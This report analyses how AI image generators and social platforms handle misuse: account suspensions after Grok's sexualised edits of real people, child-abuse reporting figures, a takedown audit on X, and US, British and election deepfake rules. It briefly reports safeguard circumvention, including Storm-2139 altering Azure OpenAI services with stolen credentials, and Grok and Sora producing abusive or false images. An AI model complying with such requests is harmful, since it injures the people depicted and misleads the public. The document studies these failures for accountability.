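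AI Forensics thought the paywall showed what was wrong with X's approach, because it let X charge for the ability to make these pictures. That criticism is somewhat unfair for @Grok, where a block on these edits accompanied the paywall, but it fits the other versions of Grok, where xAI left the same edits unblocked for six more days. Holding users responsible for their requests also requires the company to find them and act. X told the Canadian regulator that it had suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police, but the published findings do not give the number of suspensions.

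## What does suspending accounts add?

Suspending an account can stop someone from abusing an image generator again, but it usually comes too late for the first person they target. In a large sample of public Grok conversations from early 2026, suspending every abuser right after their first recorded case would have prevented at most 45% of the cases in the sample. The actual benefit could be larger, because the sample missed a lot of repeat use, or smaller, because people can open new accounts.

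### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires, describes how the company enforces its rules against accounts. An automated system records each account's violations and warns users that they may lose the account. If the misuse continues, OpenAI can cut off access to one service or close the account. A human reviewer has usually checked the violations that count towards closure, and a person also reads any appeal.

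According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company bans anyone who uploads child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or tries to generate it, and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. One violation is enough for a ban, and because attempts count, OpenAI can ban a user even if it blocked all of their requests. OpenAI scans uploaded images and videos with a classifier and compares them with known abusive files. If the classifier flags a file, OpenAI withholds it until a moderator decides whether it is illegal.

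NCMEC deals only with children, so a sexual deepfake of an adult doesn't trigger a report to it, and what happens to the user depends on the company's own rules. OpenAI says it considers the severity of a violation and the user's record. It is less specific about image misuse. The Images 2.5 system card mentions suspending accounts for ongoing patterns of misuse only in its discussion of biological risks.

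Many people reach a generator through another company's app, which makes enforcement harder. When someone misuses it this way, OpenAI notifies the app's developer and gives them a chance to ban that person. If the problem persists and the developer does nothing, OpenAI bans the developer, which also cuts off the app's innocent users.

Some banned users come back under new accounts, and OpenAI has investigators who look for them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, says that a ban may extend to the same person's other accounts and that the company tries to detect new ones. It doesn't say how often the company succeeds in detecting them.

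### Nine users, 309 cases

Fontana and colleagues provide the best public evidence on how much abuse comes from repeat users. X had turned down their request for research access to its data, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies page at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Each visit collected about 20 recent conversations. They collected 2,039,067 conversations in total, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and they could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

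An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, then flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher checked them all by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some may have been consensual. Excluding all 57 lowers the share to 2.94%.

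About 86% of the confirmed abuse conversations had a single target, and 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. The model classed 23% of the targets as private individuals, but when the researchers checked its judgments of targets' public roles, only 52% were correct.

About 60% of the conversations included a request to make clothing more revealing, and 42% a request to remove clothing or show more skin. Three quarters combined at least two kinds of change.

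The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, 4.2% of the 19,998 people who had asked Grok for an image. Of these users, 669 had one case each, and the other 170 accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2%. The nine users with the most cases accounted for 309, a fifth of the total and an average of 34 each.

Suspending a user after a first case can prevent only that user's later cases. The 839 users accounted for 1,526 cases, so suspension could have prevented at most 1,526 − 839 = 687 of them, or 45%. This assumes that X detected every first case instantly and that nobody opened a new account.

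A platform that waits for a second case before suspending an account could still prevent most of the cases from repeat users. The 170 repeat users had 857 cases between them, of which 340 were first or second cases and 517 came later.

| Rule | Accounts suspended | Most cases it could have prevented | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend after the first case | 839 | 687 | 45% |
| Suspend after the second case | 170 | 517 | 34% |

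The second rule keeps three quarters of the benefit while suspending a fifth as many accounts. A company worried about banning innocent people could reasonably prefer it, but it would allow 170 more sexualised images of real people. Temporarily limiting image editing after the first case and banning the account after the second might prevent many of those images.

The nine heaviest users matter under either rule. Stopping each of them after one case would have prevented 300 of the 687 cases, nearly half. X could have noticed these users without a sophisticated detection system, because they averaged 34 cases each in a partial sample of five weeks.

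### Why the sample makes repeat users look rare

A sample of conversations makes many repeat users look like one-off users. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten abusive images, and each image has a one in ten chance of appearing in a researcher's sample. On average, the sample will contain 1,000 images from about 651 people, and 387 of them will appear only once. The researcher would calculate that suspending people after their first case could prevent at most 35% of the sampled images, but the true figure, with perfect detection, is 90%.

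Nobody outside X knows what share of Grok's public conversations Fontana and colleagues collected, so this example can't be used to correct the 45%. Their method may have made some repeat use easier to see, because each visit returned the latest 20 or so conversations, and someone who made several edits within a few minutes could appear several times in one visit. But anyone whose other cases fell before 19 February or after 27 March would look like a one-off user, as would anyone who spread requests over several accounts.

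The study covers only conversations in which Grok made an image, so it gives no refusal rate and can't distinguish someone who failed 50 times before succeeding from someone who succeeded on the first try. X could tell these users apart and could have suspended the first one before the request that worked. Enforcement that counts failed attempts could therefore do better than the 45% suggests, and could even protect some first targets.

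The estimate could also be too high. If half of the 687 later cases came from people who would have carried on under new accounts, suspension could have prevented at most about 23%.

### Making a ban stick

How much a ban achieves depends on how hard it is to get another account. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit that investigates online abuse, looked at who was using Grok when its use to undress people in photos was at its height. CIR's *Grok'd* analyses 1,625 requests for abusive images collected from X in a single hour on 7 January 2026. About 72% concerned pictures of women, and 98% of those requests were sexualised.

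CIR reported that prolific users were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse, but did not say how much. It found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 most active accounts, in countries including the United States, Britain, Canada, India and Brazil. Some of these users lived in places where what they did may be a crime.

CIR had suspected that people were creating new accounts to avoid being identified. Six of the 20 accounts were opened in 2025, but this is only weak support because any opened early that year were already many months old. A ban would hurt the owners of the 14 older accounts more than someone with a throwaway account, because they would also lose their followers and posts.

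The snapshot is weak evidence about Grok's users in general. It covers only one hour, and CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, so it would have missed abuse phrased in other ways.

CIR suggested using payment to hold users accountable. It accepted that the January paywall would only put a price on abuse unless X combined it with effective safeguards, but pointed out that billing details make users easier to identify and make it harder for banned users to return. X's acceptance of cryptocurrency weakens this argument, but CIR thought that having to pay would still deter many casual abusers.

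The later Grok data suggest that requiring payment is not enough by itself to stop misuse. Fontana and colleagues collected all of their conversations after the paywall went up, so the nine heaviest users were presumably paying customers whom X could have identified. These users still made an average of 34 recorded images each. The data do not show whether X eventually suspended any of them.

A ban also has to cover every way into the same model. When CIR wrote its analysis in January, anyone could use the Grok website without logging in. Someone suspended from X could keep making pictures there, and the company had no account to suspend.

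### What the published numbers count

Hardly any company publishes how many people it suspended for misusing an image generator, though that would be the most useful figure. The available numbers mostly concern children and are easy to misread.

Reports to NCMEC that involve generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the 2025 reports were not about people making abusive images, so the totals don't show how much that activity grew.

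| Reports in 2025 | What they concerned |
|---|---|
| 1.1 million | Files that Amazon's AI services found in training data |
| More than 12,000 | Files that other companies found in training data |
| More than 7,000 | Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM |
| More than 30,000 | Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request |
| More than 145,000 | Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abusive file, without a written request |
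| More than 3,000 | Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat |
| More than 133,000 | Some link to AI, but too little information to say what it was |

Amazon's reports could not lead to a suspension because no user was involved. The company had scanned training material it gathered from outside sources and found matches with known abusive files. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the 380,000 reports it filed in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on.

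The two rows that clearly describe people making, trying to make or possessing abusive images add up to about 37,000 reports, or 2.5% of the 1.5 million. Adding the 145,000 brings the share to about 12%, but some of those users may have uploaded an existing file to a chatbot without trying to make a new picture. The 133,000 unclear reports could include many more cases of misuse. The 1.5 million total is therefore much higher than the number of known attempts to generate CSAM, while 37,000 is probably too low.

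Companies have often failed to label AI-generated files in their reports to NCMEC. From January 2023 to December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in those reports. The companies had marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023.

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC have also risen steeply, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. More abuse, more users and better detection could all have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each did.

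These figures count reports, not banned people. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that the company may file several reports about one user or file, and sends more when it learns more about a serious case. A single report can also cover several files. Some reports concern uses other than image generation. OpenAI has found people uploading CSAM and asking ChatGPT to describe it, or including it in sexual role-play.

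OpenAI also reports on its moderation in the EU, but this reporting could mislead readers looking for suspensions. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company records warnings under the heading for suspensions. One piece of content can also produce several recorded actions, such as removing it and closing the account.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. But Claude has no image generator, and the total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic also filed 15,079 reports with NCMEC in those six months, 84% of which came from matching uploads with known abusive files.

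Other companies disclose less. Ars Technica noted that Google publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC but not what share of them involves AI. Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Midjourney and xAI do not appear to publish how many people they have suspended for misusing their image generators.

Even a complete count of suspensions would be hard to interpret. Ten thousand bans might mean that 10,000 people were stopped, or that 1,000 people kept coming back and were each banned ten times. A company could make the figure much more useful by also reporting how many abusive images each account had made before its suspension and how many banned users it caught returning.

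### When the account reveals more than the picture

Some misuse can be recognized only by looking at an account's requests together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The group used ChatGPT to make a logo and a portrait of a fictitious receptionist. An output classifier would not flag either picture as abusive. The group's other requests revealed the scam, since they included messages pressing victims for money and daily reports estimating how much more each victim could pay.

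OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and an API customer over a scam that it judged was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though it could not confirm the scammers' own figures. A second group made fake New York State Bar Association membership cards while posing as lawyers who could recover stolen money.

These cases help make up for a weakness in OpenAI's image checks, which did worst on wrongdoing. Investigators who can read the surrounding conversations have far more information. But these are only the cases OpenAI found, so they don't show how many similar groups the company missed.

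A ban may not end the operation either. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and OpenAI later banned the account. The user's status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider operation also ran AI models on its own computers, where no provider could suspend its access.

Suspension works poorly when the person misusing an account has taken it from somebody else. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in US federal court. It alleged that the group had collected customers' exposed login credentials, used them to get into AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered what the services would do. The group then allegedly sold access to other people, with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Closing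 the accounts would have punished those customers, and the group could have switched to other credentials.

Microsoft cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. It also took legal action against the business, and a court order let it seize a website central to the operation. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members of the group began speculating about who would be named, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers blaming others. In February Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it accused of developing the tools. It said it was preparing to refer cases to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

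Unlike a ban, which affects one login at a time, a lawsuit like this can target the people who build and sell an abusive service. But lawsuits are slow, and few victims or small companies could afford one. Microsoft has not shown how many abusive images this one prevented, and sellers outside the group may have taken over some of the group's customers.

### Wrongful bans

A company that suspends users based only on a classifier's flags will suspend many who did nothing wrong. In the Grok study, the human reviewer confirmed only 58% of the conversations that Qwen3.5 flagged. The researchers wanted a sensitive detector and always planned to check its results, so the 42% it got wrong did no harm. If X had suspended users based on the same flags without checking them, many would have lost their accounts by mistake.

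Human review helps, but reviewers don't always agree. Three of the researchers independently labelled 200 of the conversations and agreed on most of them. They disagreed over questions that moderators also face, with less time to answer them: whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and edited images showed the same person, and whether the result counted as intimate.

Requiring several violations before a ban protects users from random errors but does little about systematic ones. Someone who often edits swimwear photographs of herself might be flagged repeatedly for the same mistaken reason. Such cases are hard to judge. In the Grok study, 57 users phrased requests in the first person, and the researchers could not tell whether those users were the people in the pictures.

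Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are wrong. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals with Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and it overturned 42,000 bans. That is 10.6% of the appeals but less than 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate could be higher than 0.4%, since some wrongly banned users never appeal. It is probably well below 10.6%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal than spammers do. None of these bans was for generating images, and mistakes may be more common where a decision depends on consent.

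Social platforms reverse more of their decisions. The European Commission reports that they overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own systems. That figure covers removed and demoted posts as well as suspensions, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's.

A false report of child abuse harms the accused user and takes up time that investigators could have spent on real abuse. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to technology companies because he worried that some were sending NCMEC too little information to protect children or prosecute suspects.

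Fairer bans often require more surveillance. To judge a pattern of requests, a company has to keep a record of them, and its staff may have to look at private photographs. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and have a duty of confidentiality. A company could protect privacy better by storing only the number and type of violations, but then a user who appealed would have no evidence to point to. To catch banned users who return, a company has to keep something that identifies them, and if it requires payment or identity documents for access, other users lose their anonymity too.

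Independent review has the same problem. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes between EU users and social platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. In the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, the platforms could not or would not share the content that led to the decision, so the centre could not judge whether the suspension was justified. When the content is suspected CSAM, a platform may have no lawful way to share it with a private appeals body.

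## How well do social platforms remove sexual deepfakes?

Platforms seem to do a poor job of removing sexual deepfakes when only their own rules require it. In the best available test, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues reported 50 AI-generated nude pictures to X (*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, 2024). Within about a day, X removed all 25 pictures reported as copyright infringements, but after three weeks it had removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity. The United States and Britain have since introduced stricter rules, but nobody appears to have published removal times that would show whether those rules work.

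### Reports and fingerprints

Most removals of sexual deepfakes depend on someone finding the picture and reporting it, and that person is often the woman it depicts. Qiwei Li, who led the test on X, describes this work in a University of Michigan article, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026). The woman depicted has to search for the abusive pictures, document them, report them and check what happened, then start again when a picture turns up on another site. Fontana and colleagues cite an interview study, also led by Li, in which victims often found platforms' reporting systems opaque, hostile and ineffective.

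Hash matching software converts a picture into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and adds it to a list. Platforms that use the list compare each new upload with it. According to Ofcom, this can catch similar versions of a picture as well as exact copies. The main list for adults is StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL. Victims create the hash on their own device and submit only the hash, so they don't have to send the picture to the charity or the platforms.

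Hash matching can catch copies of a known picture, but not a new deepfake of the same person. In a simplified example, a hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros, and a platform treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in no more than 31 places. A resized copy might differ from the original in ten places, so it would match. Two unrelated pictures would typically differ in about 128. A new deepfake of the woman in the original picture, in another pose and room, would also differ in about 128 places and would not match, because the hash records visual patterns, not who is in the picture.

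Every newly generated picture therefore needs its own entry on the list, and a generator can make another in seconds. A platform could treat less similar hashes as matches, but it would then block more innocent pictures, perhaps including the clothed photograph that the abuser started from. The method also misses some edited copies of pictures already on the list.

Hash matching also takes effect later for deepfakes than for real photographs. Someone who sent an intimate photograph to a former partner may still have a copy, and can add its hash to the list before the former partner posts it. The target of a deepfake usually doesn't learn of it until somebody has shared it. By then the list can't prevent the first post, but it can still stop copies on every platform that uses it.

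A platform can remove any confirmed hash match for CSAM because no lawful version exists. A match for an adult nude doesn't show that the picture is illegal, because adult nudity is often lawful, and X allows it if the people shown consented. The platform therefore has to rely on the word of whoever submitted the hash or investigate further.

### Copyright claims and nudity reports on X

Qiwei and colleagues used an AI model to make nude pictures of five invented women. They ran the pictures through facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five from each of ten new X accounts. They waited at least ten days to give X a chance to find the pictures on its own, but all 50 were still up when they reported them.

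They then posed as the women in the pictures. For five of the accounts, they used X's form for non-consensual nudity and said each picture showed the person reporting it. For the other five, they claimed to own the copyright under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. Both types of report said that the woman did not consent and asked X to remove the picture immediately.

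| | Copyright claim | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| What happened to the five posting accounts | Temporary suspension and an email about the claim | No penalty or notification |
| Average views per picture | 7.4 | 9.1 |

X's policy banned sexual deepfakes and called for the immediate, permanent suspension of anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity, but X suspended only the accounts accused of infringing copyright.

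The 25 results in each group were probably not independent. For each woman, X removed all the copyright-reported pictures within minutes of each other, so it may have made five copyright decisions rather than 25. If it handled the nudity reports the same way, the test compared five successes with five failures. Such a complete split would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the difference between the two routes is still convincing. But five failures are weaker evidence than 25 that nudity reports never worked. If X had been acting on a third of such reports, all five would still have failed about 13% of the time.

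X removed the pictures in the copyright group even though they had fewer views than the ones it left up, so the small audience doesn't explain the failures. A better explanation is that the copyright claims contained more information. X required a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal statement. When the researchers sent a brief copyright message in an earlier trial, X asked for more details before acting. The study covered only one platform and only pictures of young white women, so other victims might have had different results.

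In another trial, when the researchers reported one copy of a picture, X left an identical copy online, even if the same account had posted both. Basic hash matching would have found the second copy.

Copyright claims are a poor substitute for a nudity reporting system that works. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman may have a claim if somebody altered her selfie, but probably not if a friend took the photograph. X also sends the claimant's name and address to the person who posted the picture, who may be the person harassing her. In *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the DMCA is ineffective for intimate images because Congress designed it to protect copyright holders.

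The University of Michigan reported the results again in May 2026, ahead of the study's publication at a conference that October. Li concluded, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Legal pressure is a plausible explanation, but the copyright claims also included extra information, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The data are also from X in 2024, before US law put any such pressure on platforms to act on reports of non-consensual nudity.

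### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic deepfakes. The ban took effect when President Trump signed the law on 19 May 2025. Platforms had a year to prepare for their own duties, which took effect on 19 May 2026.

A platform must give the person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, a clear way to request removal. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the picture, contact details, and a brief statement saying the person believes in good faith that the picture was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make "reasonable efforts" to remove any known identical copies.

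The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, enforces these duties. It can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to an FTC warning letter. X ignored the researchers' 25 nudity reports. If a platform ignored 25 valid requests and the FTC counted each as one violation, the penalties could reach about $1.3 million.

The law covers services open to the public that mainly host their users' material or regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It excludes email and internet access providers. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan expect the law to cover messaging and gaming services as well as social networks.

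This law's definition of an intimate image excludes much of what people would call sexual deepfakes. It covers exposed genitals and female nipples, sexual acts and sexual fluids. A picture of a woman in a bikini probably doesn't qualify, even if she finds it humiliating or clearly refused to allow it. Much of what Grok produced in January 2026 showed people in bikinis or underwear, so a platform could leave many such pictures online without breaking the law.

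The duty to remove copies is also narrow. It covers "known identical copies", which need not include a cropped version or a second deepfake made from the same photograph. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to remove "duplicates" but doesn't require them to look for new pictures of the same person. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that the vague requirements let companies choose whether to do the minimum or make a serious effort.

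### How much can happen in 48 hours

The 48-hour deadline starts when the platform receives a valid request, which may be long after the picture was posted. Qiwei and colleagues cite research in which online posts peaked within 30 hours. A platform could therefore meet every deadline and still remove many pictures after most of their viewers had seen them.

Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024, more than two years before the 48-hour removal deadline applied. The Verge reported that one post drew about 45 million views and stayed up for roughly 17 hours. That removal would have met the deadline even if Swift had requested it as soon as the post appeared.

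X later blocked searches for her name for about two days. This crude emergency measure made the pictures harder to find, but it also hid ordinary posts about one of the most famous people in the world. X could hardly do the same for a private individual who shares a name with thousands of others.

The news site 404 Media linked the pictures to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft also acted late, tightening the tool's restrictions after the pictures had spread. A hash list could have blocked saved copies from other platforms, but only after someone had found the pictures and added them to the list.

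### What platforms have done since May

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the Take It Down Act's deadline, it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that named the Act.

Finding the right form could still be difficult. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content" and did not appear to let people report them without an account, although a woman can be targeted on a network she has never joined. TikTok had an online form, but Indicator could not find a dedicated option in the app. In a separate review, Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for paid removal services could push the official forms down in search results.

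Indicator found that most platforms had the forms, but it didn't test whether they removed reported pictures within 48 hours. X also had a form for non-consensual nudity in 2024, but the researchers' 25 reports through it led to no removals.

The FTC has asked companies to go further than the law requires. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency sent letters urging companies to share hashes with StopNCII for adults and with NCMEC for minors. Sharing them could help other platforms block a picture reported to one. The agency also told platforms to give each request a number so that victims could follow its progress.

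When enforcement began, the FTC opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make them (FTC, 2026). It also sent warning letters to 12 companies behind nudify tools, which the FTC said appeared to have no removal process. In a September notice, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC again asked victims to report missed deadlines.

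By early December, the FTC did not appear to have sued or fined any platform under the Act. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so this doesn't mean that platforms are complying or that the agency has lost interest. In Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates said court cases would be needed to make companies implement the law properly. NCOSE, a US group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, was more optimistic in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* and welcomed the first seizures of website domains under the law. Those seizures don't show how fast a mainstream social network responds to a removal request.

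Repeating the 2024 test through X's new reporting option would be a much better check. The new test would need a larger and more varied set of invented people, with reports spread over several weeks so that X could not handle them all in a few batches. It should also include copies that the researchers do not report, because the law now requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove those too.

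### Britain's rules on copies

In Britain, Ofcom has put more emphasis on stopping known pictures from reappearing. In its *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, Ofcom announced that it would recommend hash matching for intimate images to certain services. The measures came into force on 30 September. A service that does not use hash matching must show that it limits the spread of these images by equally effective means (Ofcom, 2026). Services that break the underlying legal duties can face the same maximum fine as X.

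These measures let a platform block a known picture without waiting for the victim to find and report each new copy, but they would do little against a user who generates a new deepfake for every post. Services have a separate duty to remove illegal images quickly once they know about them, and Ofcom's continuing case against X is partly about that duty.

Ofcom is concentrating on pornography sites and messaging services, where it considers the risk particularly high. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), last updated on 26 October, reports that Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult services. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system. Several others had blocked visitors from Britain, which reduces exposure there but leaves the pictures available elsewhere.

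These are early signs that the rules have changed what companies do, but Ofcom has not reported how many uploads the new systems stopped. To judge those systems, it would also need to know how many abusive pictures got through, and the matching software cannot count pictures it doesn't recognise.

David Wright, chief executive of SWGfL, called compulsory hash matching "a vital shift" towards prevention. He is not a neutral judge of the technology, because SWGfL runs StopNCII and works with Ofcom on the programme. His argument is still sound for pictures already on the hash list, since blocking an upload helps the victim more than removing the picture two days later.

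Britain has also changed its law to require removal within 48 hours of a report. Ofcom planned to consult by the end of 2026 on how to reflect this in its codes.

### Would fast removal take down lawful pictures too?

Critics of the Take It Down Act worry that people will use it to remove pictures they merely dislike. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the law professor Jess Miers points out that the person making a request does not have to swear to the request under penalty of perjury or provide evidence that they did not consent. The platform has 48 hours to work out who is asking, who is in the picture and whether that person agreed to its publication. The person who posted the picture is not guaranteed a chance to object.

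The law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it later turns out to be lawful. Platforms risk a penalty for wrongly leaving a picture up, but very little for wrongly removing it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She was especially worried about false reports against trans people and against sex workers who had consented to their pictures, and about the removal of political speech.

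Trump gave critics another reason to worry when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Pfefferkorn expected uneven enforcement, with companies close to his administration, particularly X, facing few consequences. The definition requires nudity or sexual activity, so a narrow reading would exclude most political satire, but a moderator with a queue of requests and a deadline may read it more broadly.

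The audit of X offers some support for this objection. The women who claimed copyright did not exist, the researchers had picked their addresses at random, and US law generally gives no copyright in a picture made entirely by AI. X still granted all 25 claims in about a day, under a law with stronger protections against false claims than the Take It Down Act has. The results show how well legal pressure can work, but they also suggest that X did little to check who was making the claims.

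Victims' advocates are more concerned about delay. NCOSE celebrated the 48-hour duty as a central achievement of the law because it gives victims a new right to prompt removal. The nudity reports in the audit show why victims wanted this right. Three weeks without a response harms the person depicted much more than temporarily losing a lawful post harms a user, and removing a picture can't make viewers forget it.

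That addresses the complaint about speed better than the one about false claims. If a platform removes a sex worker's lawful pictures, she may lose income, and the law gives her no right to have them restored. Li, who favours legal pressure on platforms, also warned that fast mandatory removal "risks creating collateral damage".

Neither side can yet say how often platforms remove lawful pictures under the Act. Techdirt (2026) criticised the lack of an appeal and of any penalty for bad-faith requests, and called on platforms to report how their systems were working. Useful reports would state how many requests each platform received, how long it took to act, how many requests it rejected and why, and how many pictures it later restored.

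Congress could address much of the objection without slowing removals. A platform could remove the picture within 48 hours, then let the person who posted it appeal, and restore it if the request proved false. A penalty for knowingly false requests would discourage some abuse, but it would have to spare victims who make honest mistakes, or some would be too frightened to report.

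## Which layer limits political and celebrity deepfakes?

The generator's own rules probably do the most to limit political and celebrity deepfakes, because platforms leave many of them up and often fail to label them. But a company's rules bind only the people who use its tools. By 11 October 2026, political advertisers in the US midterms had spent at least $137 million on ads made at least partly with AI, and 73% of those ads did not disclose its use.

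### Why platforms leave so much of it up

The Take It Down Act covers only sexual images, and no comparable federal law requires US platforms to remove non-sexual deepfakes of politicians. Much of this material is lawful, because satire and a good deal of unfair or wrong political speech have strong legal protection. Even the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill against deceptive AI content about federal candidates, made exceptions for protected speech when OpenAI (2024) endorsed it, and it was still a bill in 2026.

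To remove political fakes fairly, a moderator must judge whether viewers will take each one as a joke, and the answer can change when somebody reposts it without the caption. Labeling the fakes avoids that judgment but leaves them in circulation. Only the generator can stop a realistic fake of a candidate from being made.

For celebrities, consent often matters more than truth, because an actor may object to appearing in a video even if everyone knows it is fake. A company can record consent in advance, but it can't do the same for the facts of a future news event. OpenAI built Sora's rules for real people around consent.

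### A quarter of a million requests

OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the 2024 US election. At the time, OpenAI's DALL·E generator was supposed to decline any request for an image of a real person. This rule was simple to apply because a checker only had to recognise the name, without inferring what the picture was for.

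The estimate is equivalent to about 8,000 requests a day, so demand was high and the safeguard was stopping a lot of it. It is much weaker evidence about deception, because a request for a birthday card with Biden on it counted the same as one for a faked arrest, and one person who tried five times could count five times. OpenAI did not report how many similar requests got through, or how many came from people who then used another generator. It also did not separate refusals by the chat model from blocks by a classifier.

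There is no comparable number for 2026. OpenAI has loosened its rule on public figures since 2024, so it would now permit many of the requests it turned down then.

OpenAI used narrower rules for the midterms. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October, two weeks before the vote, that requests for images of election interference, or images that might discourage voting, would now produce cartoon-style illustrations. This form of safe completion is sensible because a photorealistic picture of an official throwing away ballots could pass as evidence of fraud, while a cartoon of the same scene would fool few people and still serve a satirist. OpenAI's bans on election interference and on discouraging people from voting also apply to cartoons.

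OpenAI has not published how often it applied the cartoon style or how many realistic scenes still got through. In its September test of Images 2.5, very few hostile political prompts produced an unsafe image, but that test came before the announcement. In the same system card, OpenAI warned that the new model's realism could make political deepfakes more convincing if safeguards failed.

Google's election statement focuses on AI as a source of information, according to Tech Policy Press's comparison of three companies' midterm plans.

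### Consent on Sora

OpenAI was stricter about video than about images. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the Sora app tried to block videos of public figures unless they had registered through its characters feature. The Washington Post (2025) reported that registering meant uploading a short video of one's own face. Celebrities therefore had to opt out of ChatGPT's images but opt in to Sora's videos, and the opt-in rule is safer for people who have never heard of the tool.

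Dead people could not register with Sora, and at first it did not block videos of them. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some of them demeaning. In October 2025, about two weeks after the app's launch, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI also let estates and other authorised representatives ask it to exclude a person's likeness. This opt-out protects the dead only if someone with the authority to object notices the videos and does so.

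By March 2026, people who had registered could choose stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. Watermarking, however, had become weaker. Every Sora video carried a visible watermark at launch, but in March OpenAI promised one only on "many" videos and on all shared videos made from uploaded photographs of people.

OpenAI published those rules on 23 March and announced the next day that it was closing Sora, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The app and website closed in April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies build Sora into their own products. Saved clips can still circulate, and the choices people registered with OpenAI never applied to rival video generators.

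### False news without a famous face

Rules about likeness do little to stop false stories about invented officials or anonymous crowds. Rubinson and Chomnalez (October 2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora* that NewsGuard had asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 provably false claims. Sora produced realistic videos for 16 (80%). Five of the 20 claims had originated with Russian disinformation operations.

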